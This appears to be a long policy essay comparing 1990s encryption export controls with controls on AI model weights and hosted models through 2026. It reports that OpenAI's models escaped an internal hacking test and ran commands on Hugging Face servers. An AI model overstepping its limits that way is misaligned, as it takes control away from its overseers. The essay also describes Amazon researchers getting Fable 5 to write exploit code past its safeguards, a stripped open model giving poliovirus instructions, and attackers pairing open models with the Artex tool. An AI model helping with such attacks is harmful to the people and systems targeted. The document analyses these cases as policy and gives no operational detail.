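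The export rules apply when a company sends weights privately to a single foreign customer, because it has not published them. The same is probably true when a developer shares weights only with approved researchers. Most such transfers need no licence because BIS has no list entry for weights, but the government can still block transfers to embargoed countries and to certain military users. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular product immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

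### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in January 2025, a week before it left office. It wanted to keep the most advanced models from malicious users while letting allies have them. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (AGORA, 2025) required a licence to send the listed weights to any other country. Officials would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan.

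Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations in training. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 would have crossed it and GPT-5 would not have. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained on chips subject to American controls, including later fine-tuned versions.

Companies from the 19 favoured places could store their weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre met security conditions. Their permanent foreign employees could also work with the weights.

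The rule did not cover published weights, because published software and technology are outside the export rules. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that this exclusion extended to models derived from open ones, unless a developer trained them much further. The weights could then be controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations (a quarter of the main threshold) or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

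BIS would also not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it took to match the most capable open model. If a developer published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to that figure, and closed models between the two would no longer need a licence. A Chinese release could raise the threshold as easily as an American one. This adjustment was an automatic version of the foreign-availability test that President Clinton's 1996 order had ended for encryption.

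The test might have worked badly because it measured capability by counting operations. Kimi K2.5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. If matching the best open model took that little computation, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations, and Grok 4 would have remained under control even though anyone could download a comparable model. The provision's wording did not guarantee that every closed model weaker than the best open one would be freed from control, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe it that way.

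*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the exemption for leaving most open development outside the rule. The rule would have changed little for developers of closed models, who already keep their weights secret for commercial reasons. It would mainly have affected where they stored copies and how well they guarded them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but it was not enforced, so nobody had to comply.

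### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the dispute to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

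In a letter that arrived on the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreigner access. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

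The two sides disagreed sharply about the danger. David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and had acted only when it refused. He compared what the technique unlocked to a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence.

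Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked, among other things, whether open-weight models still in unrestricted use had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access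 to future models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about serious misuse.

Export control again served as a bargaining tool. In 1996 companies could export 56-bit encryption if they committed to key recovery, and in 2026 Anthropic got its models back after agreeing to new safeguards.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Fable 5's users receive its answers but never its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might have been trying to control:

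- **The weights.** Export law fits these best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- **The answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a hacking tool. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
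- **Access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case that export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as goods, and that they are meant to govern technology such as an AI model with both civilian and military uses. The government could also argue that giving someone access to a model passes on much of the technology, because access makes distillation possible.

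Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Object code is a close comparison for distillation, because a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to something like the source. Yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export.

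The rule Lutnick cited also seems too narrow to justify his order. It concerned military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order cut off every foreigner, which would include a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving a judge little reason to decide the issue. The encryption lawsuits had similarly become less urgent when the rules changed in January 2000.

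### Closed and open models under the order

Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout, but the order had an immediate effect on Fable 5 because Anthropic still controlled every copy the public could use. If the company had posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. The government could not have recalled those copies, and Anthropic could not have added the new classifier to them.

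Controlling one company's model did not let the government control the capability it was worried about. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Cody's argument about substitutes is strong for this exploit, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do other things that the open models of the time could not.

The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that users anywhere could run it on their own hardware, which Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see as a response to the order. A leading model can't be trained overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. But the advertised advantage was real, since Anthropic's foreign customers had lost both models for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

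Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that the ban shut most engineers at the leading American companies out of their own models, since up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the ban's reach, because the order did not apply to foreign-born people who had become citizens or permanent residents.

Hosted models remained under informal control after the order ended. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, and said such restrictions should not become normal practice.

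### The voluntary review and the dispute over Chinese models

In early June, shortly before the Anthropic order, President Trump called for a voluntary system in which the government tests advanced models before release. Officials described the system to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on 4 August. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the system exempted open-weight models but that officials were considering adding them. The White House finished the framework that month without publishing it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the White House may have exempted open-weight models because it wants more American ones to compete with Chinese ones.

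Under the exemption, officials review the models whose problems are easiest to correct later. This matters little while the best open models are Chinese, but would matter a great deal if an American company published a model as strong as its best closed one.

Some officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare also mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such measures would control weights after publication. They could stop American cloud companies from offering Kimi K3, but could not remove it from computers that already had a copy. They would also restrict what Americans could obtain from abroad, which the encryption rules of the 1990s never did.

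The Chinese government is better placed to stop a Chinese model before release. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also security and "controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims. In October Beijing unexpectedly proposed its own export controls on AI. A column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not yet doing so.

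China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed the assessment by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and Chinese companies continued to publish leading models. So review before release does not have to stop open development. However, the Chinese system is also a tool of censorship and a poor template for a country with strong free-speech law.

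### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

For years American law had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule to prevent this. The rule applies to the chips themselves, so it does not have to treat remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

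A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the owner of existing chips starts using them this way. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS separately extended its licensing of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there would divert them to China.

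"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If those chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, a typical rate in training, they would take just over seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5.

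A Chinese developer could still rent fewer chips from each of several providers. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, so the developer would struggle to combine the chips for one large training run, but it could use them for small experiments or to serve customers.

The same rule deleted the January 2025 entry for model weights. Export law now has no general category for weights, closed or open, but its controls on the computing needed to produce them are broader than before.

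### The possible chokepoints

Khawam's argument depends on finding good chokepoints, and encryption offered fewer of them than AI does.

| Possible chokepoint | Counterpart for encryption in the 1990s | Who can bypass it now |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | None, since ordinary computers were enough | Smugglers, and developers who need fewer chips |
| Cloud computing | None for rented chips or hosted programs, though some download sites checked visitors' locations | Users who run open models themselves |
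| The developer before release | Government review of commercial products | Foreign developers, and at present American ones too |
| Theft of weights | Leaks of secret source code, but most strong ciphers were public | Skilled attackers and dishonest employees |

Chips are the most promising target for control because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls on chips and memory delay China's ability to train leading models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit China's computing power, but points out that DeepSeek produced competitive open models by using its chips more efficiently. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that the controls may even have sped up China's progress, since China narrowed the gap while they were in force.

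That last argument has the same weakness as the claim that export controls did nothing to limit foreign encryption. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with all the chips they wanted. Moonshot AI's shortage of capacity in July 2026, and its forecast of slower releases if it lost its foreign computing, suggest that the shortage does hold Chinese developers back. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes the reasonable middle position that the controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Officials also hoped for a delay from the encryption controls, and with chips they have a physical product to control.

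**Cloud computing** gives the government two points of control, since companies rent out both chips and finished models. ICLE's *You Can’t Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. In the 1990s the nearest equivalent was a website such as MIT's, where the university tried to keep foreigners from downloading PGP. MIT could check visitors only before they downloaded the program, and a single mistake put it abroad for good, whereas a company that hosts a model can cut off a customer later. But the narrow restriction in the June order led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not yet tell foreigners from Americans. Better identity checks would make a control more precise but would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

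Controlling **the developer before release** has the clearest precedent. Netscape and Microsoft limited the browsers they sold abroad to short keys because they needed the government's permission to export them. Export controls worked much less well on Phil Zimmermann, who gave PGP away and had no foreign sales to lose. An open-weight developer also gives its product away, but it is usually a large company with offices, investors and other products, so it would find a licence requirement hard to ignore.

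The export rules exclude published software, which is the legal obstacle they pose to controlling weights before publication. BIS already makes exceptions to this exclusion for some encryption and for gun files. It could try to add one for the most capable weights, within whatever limits the courts set on restricting speech. That would give officials a say before the files went online. But it would bind few developers outside the United States, so its value would depend on how far the best American models were ahead of those others had already published.

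Theft could defeat all the other controls on a finished model. The closest parallel in encryption is RC4, a cipher that RSA Data Security kept secret until someone posted its source code anonymously in 1994. After that, programmers everywhere could use it.

Export licensing does not prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements. To make theft harder, the government has to require developers and data centres to protect the files. The January 2025 rule partly did this by letting companies store weights abroad without a licence only if the facilities were secure, but the government withdrew the rule before any company had to meet those conditions.

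## Whether wider access protects people or endangers them

Strong encryption has probably protected far more people than it has harmed, but publishing the weights of advanced AI models may not do the same. Encryption mainly shields its user, while a model can also help its user attack someone else. In autumn 2026, hackers were using cheap open models for such attacks. Ordinary security precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks that British officials have seen so far.

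### How the 1996 committee weighed encryption

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) is the best-known official judgement that encryption does more good than harm. Thirteen of its 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the classified details did not change the broad argument.

The committee accepted that intelligence agencies would lose something. Analysts got much of their general intelligence by scanning large volumes of unencrypted traffic for interesting messages. If people encrypted most of that traffic, even with 40-bit keys, finding those messages would become vastly harder, because an analyst would have to break each one before knowing whether it was worth reading. Easier exports of 56-bit products would add little to that problem, but they would reduce the chance of decrypting an important message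 once analysts had found it.

The committee also expected encryption to impair some criminal prosecutions significantly. It was less worried about the short term, because police relied more on telephone calls than on data, and it thought the volume of unencrypted electronic information would grow faster than the use of encryption.

The committee weighed these losses against the crimes that encryption prevents. Encryption makes a company's trade secrets harder to steal, so the police have fewer thefts to investigate. The committee applied the same reasoning to impersonation and to break-ins at banks, power grids and telephone networks. It thought it was misleading to set privacy against public safety, because encryption served both.

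Its other reason was that no government could stop the spread of encryption in the long run. American interception of foreign messages would decline anyway, so looser export rules would only make some of that decline happen sooner. Tight rules could also let foreign companies take over the market, and American officials would then have less influence over the encryption people used and know less about how it worked.

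The committee's advice was more cautious than the policy that followed in 2000. It wanted to let companies export 56-bit products easily but sell stronger ones only to approved customers who would hand over decrypted data on a lawful request. It argued that keeping some controls would "buy time" and let officials see the effects of one step before taking the next. The committee also expected 56-bit keys to be good enough for most purposes for about a decade, but two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke one.

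### What became of the feared harms

The harm to policing seems to have come late. According to yearly figures from the US federal courts, investigators first reported in 2012 that encryption had made wiretaps unreadable, in four cases out of about 3,400. By 2020 the number had risen into the hundreds, out of about 2,400. These figures exclude cases in which investigators didn't request a wiretap because they expected to learn nothing from it.

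Other official numbers have been unreliable. The FBI claimed it had failed to open nearly 7,800 locked phones in 2017, then admitted it had miscounted. The Washington Post put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000. Police have also found ways around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the messages they read led to thousands of arrests.

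How much intelligence agencies lost because of encryption remains secret, and nobody can count the thefts it prevented. But in December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, officials from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised people to use encrypted messaging, even though the FBI had complained about such apps for years. Restricting encryption also did harm, for example through the weak export keys that made the FREAK and Logjam attacks possible. On this evidence, the committee's judgement has held up reasonably well.

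### Hiding a message and attacking a computer

A criminal who encrypts messages still has to commit the crime by other means, whereas a capable model can supply some of the skill the crime requires. Ransomware is a partial exception because the attacker uses encryption to commit the crime, scrambling a victim's files and demanding money for the key. But the attacker first has to break into the victim's computer, and a model can help with that.

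The mathematics of encryption also favours the defender, since users can stay ahead of faster computers by choosing longer keys, with little extra computation. Defenders have no such guaranteed advantage with AI models. If a model finds a flaw in a popular program, the developer has to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. An attacker with the same model needs only one user who has not installed the fix. Defenders have the advantage if they search for flaws first, but they may not if both sides get the model on the same day.

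Some dangers cannot be fixed with software. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test shows that safeguards on published weights can guarantee little, but it does not show that a novice could follow the instructions or that they went beyond information available in a library.

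Keeping weights secret does not prevent every harm either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an internal hacking test and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stout argues that the leading companies should therefore secure their own laboratories before asking for limits on open models.

The committee's argument that the technology would spread anyway applies more easily to AI models than its argument that the spread would be beneficial, because foreign open models follow the best American ones within months. But delaying the spread may matter more now. In 1996 the police and the NSA needed time to adjust to losing information, whereas hospitals and water companies now need time to fix security flaws that attackers could exploit.

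### The June 2026 open letter

Two days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models, security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. It drew more than 100 signers, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, 2026), and the number soon approached 150 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

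The signers argued that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws, in new code and in decades of old code, before adversaries find them. They agreed that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denied that the models were uniquely good at it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 among those that could do what had alarmed officials. Defense One (2026) quotes them as saying that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

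The ability in dispute was writing a proof of concept, a short program that shows that a flaw is real. A security team uses one to confirm the problem and check the repair, but an attacker can use the same program as a starting point. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work. She thought no fix could remove the ability without making the model less useful to defenders. Stamos thought the more important boundary was the ability to turn a proof of concept into a complete attack that ran by itself, which he said only the Mythos models could do.

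The letter is good evidence that defenders value advanced models. It gives less support to publishing weights, because the order concerned models that Anthropic hosted, filtered and could monitor, although many signers also used open models for security audits and training. If other models were just as capable, as the signers claimed, the order did little to stop attackers, but it also harmed defenders less than the signers feared.

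Hosting a model also lets its developer give defenders access before others. In May 2026, Rep. Latta's office (2026) published a letter asking the National Cyber Director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. The letter warned that existing procedures could not handle the number of flaws that AI systems were about to uncover.

That approach works best for organisations important enough to get on the list. Smaller ones may depend on tools they can run themselves. The US defence research agency DARPA has helped by open-sourcing the systems that teams built for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair software flaws automatically.

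### Open models in the attacks of late 2026

At the start of November 2026, the benefits to defenders were easier to see than the harm. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with speeding up both the discovery and repair of flaws. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using newly found flaws.

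Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said attackers were pairing automated break-in software, designed by security testers, with cheap, capable open models or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. The resulting agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

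These attackers used only old weaknesses that many organisations had neglected. The NCSC concluded that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the report from early November, because the flaws defenders were repairing were newly discovered.

The most widely used attack software was Artex, which a Chinese engineer had released that summer. It can work with any language model. Some intruders using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). According to FBI figures reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and a compromise of a cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

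The FBI found that attackers using Artex mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were capable and cheap, and showed no safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to models on its own servers, and the FBI did not distinguish between these two forms of access. If the attackers bought access from DeepSeek, the company could have closed their accounts. Amazon's investigators found groups that stole other people's access keys to AI models and used them to pay for further thefts. Some of this harm would therefore have occurred without open weights.

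The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may not hold for long. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacking agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's server causes the same harm as an attack. On 1 December the agency told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that this exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open models stay as close behind the leading models as they were in 2026, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities during 2027.

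OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says there is limited time to repair old weaknesses before such attacks become common. OpenAI has a commercial interest in defenders using its models, but the British warnings support the same view.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Artex also shows how little a developer can do after releasing something harmful. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies, altered versions and a commercial edition kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the removal. Security researchers ran some of these panels, so the count is not a count of attackers, but it shows that removing the original did not stop the spread.

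Published weights, like PGP, cannot be recalled, but people know less at the time of release about what a model will make possible. Officials understood in 1991 that PGP would hide messages from them. Later discoveries about a cipher usually reveal weaknesses that make it less useful for hiding things, and its users can switch to another. A model can become more dangerous after release if someone finds a better way to fine-tune it, or writes a program like Artex that turns a general model into a hacking tool months after its developer tested it.

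An invented example shows how much the ability to withdraw a model can matter. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden danger that would do $50 million of damage a month, and that people would discover it two months after release. If the developer hosts the model and switches it off then, the expected damage is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. If the developer has published the weights and the damage lasts two years in all, until defences catch up, the expected damage is 5% of $1.2 billion, or $60 million. Open release would have to bring at least $55 million in extra benefits to justify the added risk. For encryption the gap was smaller, because officials already knew the main danger and had little to learn by waiting.

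A release that cannot be recalled also has advantages. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models overnight, but nobody could take Kimi K2.7 away from the security teams that had downloaded it. Human-rights groups could rely on PGP for the same reason.

A government still has some power over a model after it is published. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a ban on a dangerous open model could still apply to the sites that distribute it and the cloud companies that run it. He compares this to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals ignore them. Such a ban would probably deter casual users and legitimate companies, but it would do less to stop organised groups, which can keep their own copies and, as Amazon found, steal the computing power they need.

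### Evidence that would change the balance

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that governments could collect but have mostly not published. The FBI's December warning gave no count of incidents. CISA spoke only of "numerous" attacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Investigators could record which model an attacker used and whether the attacker downloaded it or accessed it through an account.

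| What to measure | Result that would favour open release | Result that would favour holding weights back |
|---|---|---|
| How attackers obtain models | Mostly through bought or stolen accounts | Mostly by downloading weights, for tasks that hosted models refuse |
| Whether good practice still works | Well-maintained networks keep resisting attacks | Attackers regularly break into them |
| Speed of repair | Most users install fixes before attackers strike | Attackers strike first |
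| Help with biological weapons | Novices do no better than with a search engine | Novices do clearly better |

EFF opposed the June order partly because it thought nothing about Mythos was dangerous enough to justify exceptional controls. Proof that an open model gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere would therefore weaken that objection. Supporters of restrictions should become less worried if strong open models circulate for a year or two and serious attacks on organisations that follow ordinary security advice remain rare. The absence of attacks would be less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could outweigh many years without one.
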